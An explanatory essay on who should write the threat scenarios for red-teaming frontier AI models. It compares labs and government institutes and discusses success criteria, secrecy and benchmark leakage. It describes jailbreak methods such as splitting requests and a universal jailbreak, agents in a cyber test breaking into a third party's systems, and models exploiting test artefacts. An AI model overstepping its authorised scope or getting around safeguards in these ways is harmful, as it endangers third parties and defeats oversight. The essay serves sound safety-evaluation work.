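# Who should write the threat scenarios used to red-team frontier AI models

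## What a threat scenario is and how it shapes a red-team test

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or probing a system to find harmful behaviour or weaknesses before someone with bad intentions does. The people or programs that do this form the red team. Red-teaming has become a routine part of releasing a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Labs, the companies that build these models, test them before release and often invite outsiders to test them too. They then publish a system card, which describes the tests, their results and the model's safeguards.

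A red team cannot try everything, so someone must first decide what it will try. That decision starts from a threat model, which is a general account of who could cause harm with or through the AI model, how they could do it, and what currently stops them. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a guide from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), puts the threat model at the core of the exercise because it determines which tests are in scope and how testers should judge the results. A threat scenario is one concrete case within a threat model, with an actor, a goal, a target, some resources and an outcome that counts as harm. The scenario writer is the person or organization that decides what goes into the scenario, even if someone else runs the test.

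Red teams run several kinds of test. A capability test measures what a model can do, and labs usually run it with the safeguards switched off. A safeguard test measures whether refusals, filters and monitors stop people from misusing the model. A propensity test measures what the model does unasked when it has the opportunity. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers all three. OpenAI found that the model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human guidance. That put it over a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the lab has committed itself to stronger safeguards. OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help its rules forbid, on the model without the extra filters that protect the public product, and checked whether the model kept within its authorised scope when working on its own. Each kind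 of test is needed because a model that can write an excellent fraud letter may refuse every request for one, yet still mislead a customer unprompted to hit a sales target.

### Following one scenario through

In a hypothetical case, a lab wants to know whether its new model would help someone steal from a small bank with one branch, forty employees and a single clerk who pays the suppliers.

The work begins with a list of harms. Fraud has to be on that list, but its inclusion is not automatic. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the risks that twelve developers cover in their safety frameworks, the documents in which labs set out their capability thresholds. Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy dominate the table, and fraud does not appear by name. Labs may test for fraud anyway, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra,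 but if nobody lists it, the system card has no entry for it, and a reader cannot tell whether the model is safe in that respect or was never tested.

Next the writer picks an actor and a route, in this case a lone fraudster with no technical training, no contacts inside the bank and an ordinary chat subscription, who plans to pose as a supplier by email. This choice leaves out the dishonest employee who knows the approval limits and the gang that uses the model against a thousand banks at once. It also leaves out harms that involve no criminal, such as the bank's own chatbot giving a customer false advice. CSET uses a bank vault to illustrate how the choice of threat shapes the test. A bank that fears burglars will give its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank that fears a smooth talker will give it personnel files, and lockpicks would only make the smooth talker look suspicious.

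The tester then has a concrete task, which is to get the model to write an email in English that persuades the clerk to pay the supplier's next invoice of £40,000 into a new account. This leaves phone scripts, forged invoices and the same email in Polish untested. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) points out that most AI red-teaming is confined to English. Splitting a request into small steps is a known way around safeguards, so a task framed as one request may also miss the fraudster who asks for a harmless letter template, then for the supplier's tone of voice, then for a paragraph about changed bank details.

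Somebody then writes the instructions, which give each tester two hours and a chat window and forbid using other AI models to generate attacks. The test therefore no longer covers a patient attacker or one with better tools. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods, with time limits ranging from thirty minutes to two weeks, and concluded that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery".

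The success criterion, the rule for deciding which results count as findings, can change a test's outcome even when the model behaves the same way. If the scenario involves a fraudulent email asking a clerk for payment, the lab might count an attempt as successful whenever the model writes the email, or only when a fraud investigator thinks the clerk would probably have paid. A clumsy email full of mistakes would be a finding only under the first rule.

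The number of tries the attacker gets matters just as much. Suppose the model writes a usable email in 2 of every 100 attempts. The attack success rate (the share of attempted attacks that produce the harmful result, as the test defines it) is then 2% per attempt. If each fraudster gets fifty independent tries and needs only one success, the rate per fraudster is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed the same effect on a real but old model, Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat. An earlier study had tried 160 supposedly harmful prompts once each and reported a 31% success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues tried each prompt fifty times, with no jailbreak technique and a setting that makes the answers more random, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used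 different automated judges, though Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most answers.

The test ends in a published finding, perhaps a statement in the system card that the model resisted 98% of fraud attempts. The statement omits every choice described above, so it reads as a claim about fraud in general, although the test covered only one email to one clerk, written in English by a beginner with two hours. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

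### Three decisions in one

Writing the scenario therefore involves three decisions: which harms are on the list, what the concrete case is, and what counts as success. Chouldechova and colleagues formalize a similar division. They define a threat model for jailbreaking as a triple (s, D, C), where s is a rule that classifies each of the model's responses as a success or failure, D is a distribution over the harmful requests of interest, and C is the set of conditions under which the attacker works. The two divisions don't match exactly, because D covers the list of harms and part of the concrete case, while C covers the rest of the case.

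A poor choice in one part of a test's design can undo good choices in other parts. The list of harms included political activities that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited, but the ten prompts meant to represent them, out of 160, hardly did so. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one of the ten would clearly break the policy, answering seven would arguably break it, and answering the other two clearly would not.

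They also found that studies rarely define a successful attack, so what counts as success depends on the judge that scores the results, often another AI model. In their worked example, exactly half of the attacks on each of two systems succeed, and the judge scores 80% of the attacks on each system correctly. Its errors are mostly failed attacks counted as successes on one system and successful attacks counted as failures on the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

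Some harms have no agreed rule for judging them. Everyone would call a stolen £40,000 a theft, but people disagree about whether a given answer amounts to a hateful stereotype. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, call harms of this second kind dissentive risks. For these risks, choosing who sets the success criterion comes close to choosing the test's result.

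The same body doesn't have to make all three decisions. In the bank example, a legislature could put fraud on the list, a retired fraud investigator could write the case, and a banking regulator could decide how convincing an email must be to count. Real exercises already split the work. At the second Generative Red Team event, a public exercise at the DEF CON hacker conference, a team of judges spent the whole weekend ruling by hand on each report participants submitted, according to CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*.

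Software makers also write part of the threat scenario, though less visibly, when a team uses their ready-made test suite. CSET surveyed 23 red-teaming resources and found that these suites come with a threat model built in. NVIDIA's Garak, for instance, focuses on attackers who use oddly formatted prompts to make a model disregard its earlier instructions. By contrast, Inspect, a framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, leaves testers to supply their own test data. More than half of the tools that could run tests used AI to score the answers, and CSET saw none with explicit support for human scoring.

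### Where the practice comes from

The practice of playing a particular enemy is much older than AI. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. In the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The US National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when independent evaluators began playing the role of attackers against classified systems.

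Security teams now use the term "adversary emulation" for copying the known tactics of a specific group that might attack the organisation. Google says the hackers on its security red team play nation states, established hacking groups, hacktivists, lone criminals and malicious insiders, and adopt the motives, goals and favourite tools of each.

In this tradition, the system's owner has the main say over the scenario. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual division of labour. The host organisation defines the scope and threat profiles in the rules of engagement, which both sides settle before the test. The red team advises from experience, then keeps to the threat model the host has chosen.

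Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams took over the name and left much of this groundwork behind. They drew on a review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on its computer-security counterpart, and compared which stages of an exercise each set of papers covered. The AI papers reported no pre-engagement stage, the point at which a security red team and its host would agree on scope and threat model. (The neglect ran both ways, since none of the security papers described an attack on an AI component.)

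They complain that AI red teams focus on the model and ignore easier paths to the same end, as when a jailbreak extracts text anyone could find with a web search. They also complain that the teams imagine attackers without checking them against intelligence on real ones. They want AI red teams to write down an explicit threat model, keep profiles of likely attackers up to date, and rank targets by risk and by likelihood of exploitation. CSET has raised a related objection, that coaxing a chatbot into misbehaviour is closer to stress-testing software than to red-teaming in the security sense.

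The criticism probably applies more to the research literature than to the labs. A paper about a new jailbreak method has little reason to describe a scoping meeting, so a count of papers may understate what working teams do. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team starts from an explicit threat model. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta runs threat-modelling exercises to anticipate misuse and that Anthropic has written threat modelling into one of its safety standards.

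Adversary emulation also needs an adversary with a track record, such as bank fraudsters. A model that breaks rules without being asked to has no past campaigns for a red team to copy, so the scenario writer has to invent more of the scenario. Sinha and colleagues observe that in such cases the software itself is the adversary, for which the nearest precedent is the modelling of insider threats.

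### The candidates

Four groups could reasonably write the scenarios: the labs that build the models, the government institutes that test them, experts in the field where the harm would occur (the fraud investigator, in the bank example), and the public, which includes the bank's customers. How much it matters which group writes them depends on whether the choice of scenario influences what a red team finds more than the tester's skill does, which is an empirical question. If it does, an average tester whose scenario targets the weak point in the bank's defences will find more than a brilliant one whose scenario targets something else. Otherwise, spending money on better testers would do more good than debating who should write the scenarios.

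## The case for the labs that build the models

Labs usually choose the first threat scenarios for their own models because they know a model before anyone else does. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that OpenAI's internal teams generally decide first which areas to test, since they have seen the early results and know the details of development and which new abilities to expect. For example, if a new model is the first that can hold a convincing phone conversation, the lab can add phone scams to its list while a bank's fraud investigator is still focused on email scams.

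Labs also know their own safeguards. Much of OpenAI's internal red-teaming of GPT-6 Astra used the company's internal safeguard policies and the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), neither of which customers can see. OpenAI reports that this access helped its testers understand why an attack had failed and adapt it. A lab with this knowledge can aim a scenario at its weakest safeguard. If it knows that its fraud filter reads each message separately, it can write a scenario in which the fraudster splits the request into harmless pieces.

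Adversary emulation relies on a record of what adversaries have done, and for AI misuse, much of that record is in the labs' own logs. OpenAI built its main benchmarks of unsafe requests around real conversations that its existing models had handled badly. It also seeded some of its cyber tests from real sessions, and considers them much more realistic than the invented ones it used before. To test its misuse monitor, it combined borderline cases from traffic with conversations its investigators wanted the monitor to catch, and invented examples only for behaviour that had not yet appeared in use. This method is limited because traffic records only what people tried with earlier models, and a lab can draw tests only from the misuse it noticed.

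Some harms can happen before release. OpenAI's cyber threat model includes attacks that the model starts on its own during development. An outside body that receives the model shortly before launch is too late to prevent these attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a cyber test had compromised a third party's systems. OpenAI later delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It also created a test, based on the incident, that gives a model the chance to attempt a similar break-in. Only OpenAI could order these measures, even if an outsider had proposed them.

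The lab is also responsible for the release. OpenAI's leadership, for example, decides whether the safeguards are good enough for launch, which gives the company a reason to want realistic scenarios. It also has a commercial reason to want reassuring ones, and most objections to the labs start from that commercial interest.

### From a threat model to four tests

In biology and chemistry, OpenAI's threat modelling for Astra starts with a novice who wants a known pathogen, for the High threshold, and an expert who wants a new one, for the Critical threshold. OpenAI then follows the whole route to a weapon and looks for the steps where subject-matter experts expect people to get stuck, and where AI would give them help they could not have got otherwise. It also considers how those steps differ for a lone attacker, a non-state group, a state programme, an insider and an AI agent acting alone.

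For the High threshold, OpenAI assumes that the main danger is persistent probing. It thinks an attacker would probably need tailored help repeatedly, at several steps, so it worries less about a single dangerous answer that slips past one filter. The safeguards therefore aim to slow attackers down by refusing requests, blocking answers and banning accounts. The assumption also affects the success criterion, since by this reasoning a tester who extracts one forbidden paragraph has found much less than one who gets steady help for a week. Someone more worried about a trained biologist stuck on one last step would treat that paragraph as a more serious finding.

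OpenAI next wrote three scenarios for closer analysis, each with a different pathogen and a different threat actor. From these it developed a "weaponization lifecycle", a framework describing the route to a weapon, which it uses to test the safeguards. It has not published the details because they could help an attacker, but it showed the material to selected third parties for feedback and validation. The public knows almost nothing beyond the number of scenarios and the general contents of each.

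OpenAI is preparing four more scenarios for the Critical threshold. After expert reviewers and its Frontier Risk Council had commented on them, it held a two-day workshop for 25 specialists, including virologists, synthetic biologists and researchers who apply AI to biology. The workshop helped OpenAI define five bottlenecks to monitor: creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. OpenAI classes all four of its current tests for the Critical threshold under only one of these, novel design, and says it is working to cover further routes to harm.

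In cybersecurity OpenAI publishes its scenarios for catastrophic misuse, of which there are also three:

- a self-spreading exploit, meaning a working attack on a software flaw, against a widely used system
- an attack that disrupts industrial controls or other vital infrastructure
- a break-in to the international financial system that does billions of dollars of damage

For each threat scenario, OpenAI assesses whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort an attacker needs, from finding the flaw to sustaining the intrusion. It considers both small and well-funded operations, including attackers who spread harmless-looking steps across several accounts.

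These are closer to headings than to full scenarios. They include no named target, attacker or method, so publishing them reveals little. Naming the pathogen in a biological scenario would already reveal something, which is probably why OpenAI treats the two fields differently. The headings are also limited to very serious harms. They would not include the theft of £40,000 from a bank with forty employees, however often it happened, although OpenAI does test for fraud elsewhere.

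OpenAI bases its four standard tests at the High threshold on the hypothesis that a main bottleneck for a novice is learning to work in a wet lab, where people handle biological materials by hand. The hard parts are troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and seldom write down. All four tests therefore concern this know-how, mostly through experiments that have gone wrong.

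| Test | What the model gets | Who wrote the questions | Score that OpenAI treats as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal virology troubleshooting | 322 laboratory problems, some with images | Virologists, for the nonprofit SecureBio | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virologists |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 questions on serious errors in well-known published protocols | The research group FutureHouse, adapted by OpenAI | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists |
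| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions covering five stages of creating a biological threat | OpenAI with Gryphon Scientific | 80%, the score of the most common expert answers |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 questions on 52 protocols that are not available online | Scientists who had used the protocols themselves | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists |

Outside experts wrote many of the questions, but OpenAI decided that they should focus on laboratory know-how. If novices struggled mainly to obtain or spread a pathogen, a model could help them greatly with that and still do badly on most of these tests. None of the four tests measures knowledge of chemical weapons. A scenario writer who feared nerve agents most would have commissioned different tests, but OpenAI gives biology priority because the potential harm is greater, and it uses the biological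 results as indicators for both fields.

Besides the four tests, OpenAI relies on red-teaming, external testing and earlier studies of whether AI helps people in a real laboratory. It accepts that more studies of that kind could change its conclusion. OpenAI states its hypothesis openly, which counts in its favour because outsiders can then dispute it.

### A different bottleneck at Anthropic

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) uses two levels for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons.

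Anthropic and OpenAI make different guesses about what holds an attacker back, so their tests differ. In its tests for new pathogens, OpenAI mostly gives the model unpublished laboratory data and checks its predictions. Anthropic relies more on exercises in which people attempt a hard task with the model's help and experts judge the results. But both labs test whether a model can predict which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly.

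Anthropic has since released a stronger version, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews its system card and quotes passages describing two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Thirteen of the sixteen participants in the phage scenario and fourteen of the sixteen in the rare earths scenario said they could not have finished in the sixteen hours allowed without the model. Even so, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Phages don't infect people, so Anthropic could name the subject without much risk.

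Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of CB-2 but complains that nobody outside Anthropic can tell how high a score would have reached that threshold. On this evidence, Anthropic names the subject of its scenarios without making the decisive score clear, while OpenAI publishes a warning score for each test but withholds its biological scenarios.

OpenAI and Anthropic both remain in charge of writing their scenarios. OpenAI developed its own and used outside experts as advisers and reviewers. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It also engages external evaluators under its framework for complying with Californian and EU law, and their input contributes to its risk findings and launch decisions.

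Anthropic treats its choice of scenarios as something it must defend. Its *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of harm from misaligned models (those that pursue ends their developers did not intend) on a series of numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". A critic who thinks the company has overlooked a way such models could cause disaster has a specific claim to dispute.

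### What outside testers are told

The briefing that labs give outside testers largely determines how much of the scenario those testers can change. In the process Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI picks testers to suit the areas it wants to examine and considers which threat models they should take into account. It then chooses which version of the model they will use, writes the instructions and provides an interface. Ideally, each area comes with a starting hypothesis in the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

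The instructions may cover the model's known abilities and limits, its safeguards, which risks to prioritise and how to record a finding. When OpenAI wants to discover new risks, it often lets testers explore freely. More structured exercises may fix the domains and threat models in advance. A normal chat window also encourages exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers people towards specific tasks.

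The version of the model being tested also matters. Testing early versions without safeguards can reveal basic abilities, but later changes may make the findings obsolete. The released product includes every safeguard, but by then the public is already using it.

Outsiders contribute threat scenarios. Open-ended testing of the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of misleading images and pictures of self-harm, and OpenAI turned testers' prompts into automated tests. But after a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's own teams decide which findings break an existing policy and, where no policy applies, whether to write one or change what they want the model to do.

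OpenAI kept the same control when it commissioned four private firms to test Astra for jailbreaks. It gave the testers more than a customer would get, including feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Their task was to elicit behaviour that OpenAI's policies are meant to block, and OpenAI rated each jailbreak by how much prohibited behaviour it unlocked and how much it weakened the model's abilities. A tester who thought the policy itself was too lax could not have reported that under these criteria.

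### Conflicts of interest and moving thresholds

A red team inside a company works for people who want to ship the product. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with those who do. One tester recalled his boss hinting, on the fifth day of an exercise, that they should let the defenders win because it would save trouble later. Another broke into the back end of a weather-prediction system. His managers at first liked the fake disaster reports his team produced and thought of using them for promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. A tester at an e-commerce company said it aimed to be the second-least compliant firm in the industry, which was enough to avoid the regulator's attention.

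A researcher told Ren and colleagues that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines, and so run into defences the developers have already built. If that is right, the inside knowledge behind the labs' best argument helps a red team attack weaknesses the lab already suspects but makes it worse at imagining others. That would be a reason to let the lab write some of the scenarios but not all of them.

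The study can't show how common any of this is. The sample is small, more than half the participants had under a year's experience, and many worked on products very different from frontier models, such as shopping or fashion apps. Narrow scenarios also came from sources other than company managers. An expert who tested a government chatbot worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet.

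The labs can reply that they do publish findings against their own interest. OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level and accepted delays and extra friction for legitimate customers as a result. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Both disclosures had real downsides for the labs, and they are good evidence that a lab will act on a warning sign it has already defined. They are much weaker evidence about harms the lab never listed, because it has no warning signs for those. If the conflict of interest distorts anything, it is probably the list of harms, because leaving one off has no consequences for the lab at launch and is hard for a reader to notice.

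A related complaint is that the same company writes the scenario, sets the threshold and retires the test. Astra scored above the warning level on three of the four High tests. OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative and is considering dropping them, which would leave two tests, one of them with a warning. This is less worrying than it looks, because OpenAI already treats the model as High and a test that every new model passes provides little information about the next one.

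OpenAI has also given sensible reasons for retiring two of its tests for the Critical threshold. In one, a label in the test environment revealed how many candidate answers were correct, and some versions of the model picked up on it. In the other, OpenAI scored designs against another AI model's predictions, so a high score might have meant only that Astra had reproduced that model's mistakes. Astra scored below the warning level on both tests, so retiring them did not remove a warning.

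OpenAI's scoring rules can also be stricter than necessary. Astra scored 63% on the tacit-knowledge test, below the 80% threshold, but OpenAI used the more cautious figure of 90%, which counts refusals as correct answers.

Still, nothing in this arrangement requires a lab to be cautious in its next decision. OpenAI admits that thresholds for its newest biology tests are difficult to set, and it settled most of them through internal discussion and a survey of 14 external experts. Anthropic's August risk report included revised thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% that same month to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. A lab that sees its filters blocking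 legitimate users can fix them quickly, and this may well have been the right decision, but Anthropic set both the old limit and the new one. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's own programme, conclude that red-teaming needs thresholds specified from outside.

### Secret scenarios and leaked tests

The labs have a serious argument for keeping some scenarios secret. A biological scenario detailed enough to test against would specify a pathogen, the attacker's resources and the steps where the attacker would fail without help, so the written scenario would be close to a plan for an attack. If it were published, attackers would also learn which routes the lab had prepared for and could infer which ones it had not. Researchers call this an information hazard, a risk created by publishing true information. The same problem arises with jailbreaks, and Ahmad and colleagues recommend tight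 control of information, strict access rules and responsible disclosure.

The drawback is that outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's three biological scenarios were well chosen. All three might involve attackers whom the safeguards happen to stop easily. Third parties did see the material, but OpenAI selected them, and its account of the scenarios doesn't include their names or opinions.

Outsiders can correct a lab's threat scenarios only if they can see them, as a review of Anthropic's testing shows. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, posted on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model is unlikely to have reached CB-2. But because Anthropic had published the conditions of one test, a task in designing RNA sequences, the reviewers were able to find a possible flaw in it. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had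 a budget of one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated the model's ability.

They also objected that the human exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of them on chemical weapons, and that Anthropic had disclosed no independent assessment of its chemical and biological findings. At a minimum, they want a third party to see all the non-public data, put follow-up questions to the company and publish its own conclusions. This would allow public scrutiny of the findings while keeping the dangerous details secret. SecureBio has already done something similar for one of Anthropic's risk reports.

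Publishing a test also creates a risk that models will learn it. ExploitBench, a public benchmark, contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and has to build a working attack on the unfixed version. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

OpenAI suspected that Astra's score was inflated because the model had seen old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to take control. OpenAI responded with a private version of the benchmark containing 20 serious flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed its predecessor, so OpenAI's conclusion held, but the public benchmark could no longer show how much of the result came from skill.

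In this case, the answers leaked. The scenario, in which an attacker turns a known flaw into a working exploit, had been public all along, and OpenAI reused it with new material. Leakage is therefore a good reason to hide test questions but not scenarios. New material is easier to find in cybersecurity, because people disclose new flaws every month. In biology, OpenAI has had to find collaborators with unpublished laboratory results.

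The information-hazard argument justifies hiding the pathogen and the attacker's steps, but it is hard to see how it could justify hiding who wrote the scenario, who reviewed it or what result would have counted as a failure. The list of harms that a lab considered and rejected is a harder case, because a critic would learn most from it, but so might an attacker looking for something the lab had decided not to defend against.

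## The case for government institutes

A government institute could study a lab's secret biological scenarios without publishing them, and it earns nothing when the model goes on sale. The two best-known institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI, founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work appeared under the name CAISI.

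Independence is the simplest argument for the institutes. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, complains that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on assessors that companies select. That is true of most of what a system card contains, but "entirely" is an overstatement because both institutes test models before release. Taxpayers fund the institutes, whose staff don't lose money if a launch is delayed. This makes them independent of sales pressure, though they still answer to politicians.

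The institutes may also know more about real attackers. A lab's logs cover only its own users, while an intelligence agency may know about a group that has never opened an account with the lab. When OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.5 in April 2026, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. The amount of secret intelligence used in such scenarios is not public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives CAISI's biological result in a single sentence, which says the testing did not indicate a broad increase in relevant capabilities over a version of GPT-5 without the usual refusals. OpenAI discloses more about its own biological scenarios, since it at least publishes how many there are. The argument that intelligence helps the institutes write better scenarios is plausible,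 but outsiders can't check it.

Government institutes can compare models from different labs. Each lab tests its own models on its own tasks, whereas the UK's AISI gives the same tasks to models from several labs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty. On the expert tier, GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4%, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI could therefore conclude that the recent jump in cyber ability was not confined to one family of models, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily have shown alone.

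The gap between the top two models is too small to mean much. In the figures AISI supplied for the system card, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of ±12.9 points. Solving 19 of 21 tasks would produce exactly those numbers, so the expert tier probably has about 21 tasks. If so, adding or dropping one task could move the score by four or five points. Using the same tasks for every lab also doesn't ensure that they are the right tasks.

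Finally, the institutes have a public mandate. A minister can tell AISI to put fraud on its list of harms, and a member of Parliament can ask why it is missing, but neither can do the same to OpenAI. The mandate can also extend to methods. In November 2026 NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift means how much a model helps people do beyond what they already could. A bank's fraud investigator can object to the draft without an invitation from a lab.

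### Ranges, probing and chemistry questions

AISI's most elaborate scenarios are cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. One, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real systems, such as outdated software, misconfigured machines and reused passwords. The model must find these weaknesses and link them into a chain of attacks across several machines and parts of the network.

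The range's target is much smaller than those in OpenAI's headings for catastrophic misuse, so the range serves a different purpose. AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small business networks on its own if they had weak security and no active defenders. The forty-employee bank would fit that description better than any of OpenAI's headings. But the range starts after the break-in, so it would not cover the email that fools the clerk.

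AISI acknowledges other gaps. The ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so they were easier to attack than a well-run company would be. AISI also capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving as the models approached the cap, so an attacker with a larger budget might have done better. Nobody knows how much the missing defences raised the results or how much the cap lowered them.

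Whether a model passes also depends on the success criterion. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. AISI later published a figure of two in ten, according to Digital Watch. In its own cyber ranges, OpenAI awards a pass if the model succeeds at least once in sixteen trials, and GPT-5.5 passed 14 of the 15 ranges. Under that rule it would also have passed The Last Ones, but it would still have failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system and which no model had completed at the time.

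CAISI's tests of GPT-5.5 relied more on people. It ran a set of hacking challenges and a benchmark for discovering software flaws, and also had experts probe the model by hand. The experts tried using the model to find flaws, exploit them and choose targets, and when the launch version refused, they switched to one with fewer refusals. They saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model. The Last Ones leaves out target selection, because the model starts inside the network it is supposed to attack. Expert probing can easily cover such steps, but it is much harder to repeat in the same way on the next lab's model.

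For chemistry, CAISI divided the writing with Scale AI, a private company that builds tests for government and other customers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. Scale AI asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Experts then curated the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The company and its experts therefore decided on the specific cases within an area of harm that the government had chosen.

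Most earlier chemistry benchmarks used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise and refuse. DualChem asks realistic questions whose purpose is unclear. Scale tested about 30 frontier models and found that they generally answered around half the questions correctly, with the best at about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use, and whether they answered didn't depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. Openly harmful requests would not have revealed this. Scale keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them. It hopes to repeat the exercise in other fields, so it has a commercial interest in the government finding more fields to test, although that is a milder conflict than a lab's interest in passing.

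### OpenAI's questions and AISI's attack

A lab may have written the questions even when a government does the testing. AISI used its own tasks to measure GPT-5.5's capabilities, but OpenAI supplied the malicious requests that AISI used to test the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single way of getting around the safeguards that works across many requests. It got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had provided, including in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent, taking a series of actions on its own. OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the changes worked because the version it received for the retest had a configuration problem.

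OpenAI therefore made most of the scenario writer's three decisions. Its requests largely determined which harms and specific cases were tested, and its policy defined the forbidden content, while AISI contributed the skill. If OpenAI had left out a type of attack that worries the British government, this test would have produced no result for it.

The list may not have mattered much in this case, because an attack that worked on every request OpenAI supplied would probably have worked on many others. AISI would likely have reached a similar verdict with its own requests. The list matters far more when the attack fails, because a lab's list can support a finding of failure fairly well but a finding of safety only weakly. If AISI had spent six hours and found nothing, OpenAI could have announced that its safeguards withstood expert government testing, but the value of that statement would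 have depended on how demanding OpenAI's requests were.

A lab has good reasons to supply the requests. Much cyber work is dual-use, and the same question about a software flaw may come from an attacker or from the engineer trying to fix it. OpenAI has to decide which requests to block, and a tester who brought different ones might report that the safeguards had failed when they had worked as OpenAI intended. But a government might reasonably disagree with OpenAI about which requests should be blocked. It could check by bringing some requests of its own and reporting those results separately from the results for OpenAI's list.

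The failed retest is a more practical worry. OpenAI also commissioned outside red teams, and it reports that the final version blocked all the serious cyber jailbreaks that they found and OpenAI verified. AISI did not confirm that the final version blocked its own jailbreak, so the public has only OpenAI's account of that repair, even though the evidence that the safeguards had failed was independent.

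### What governments want to know

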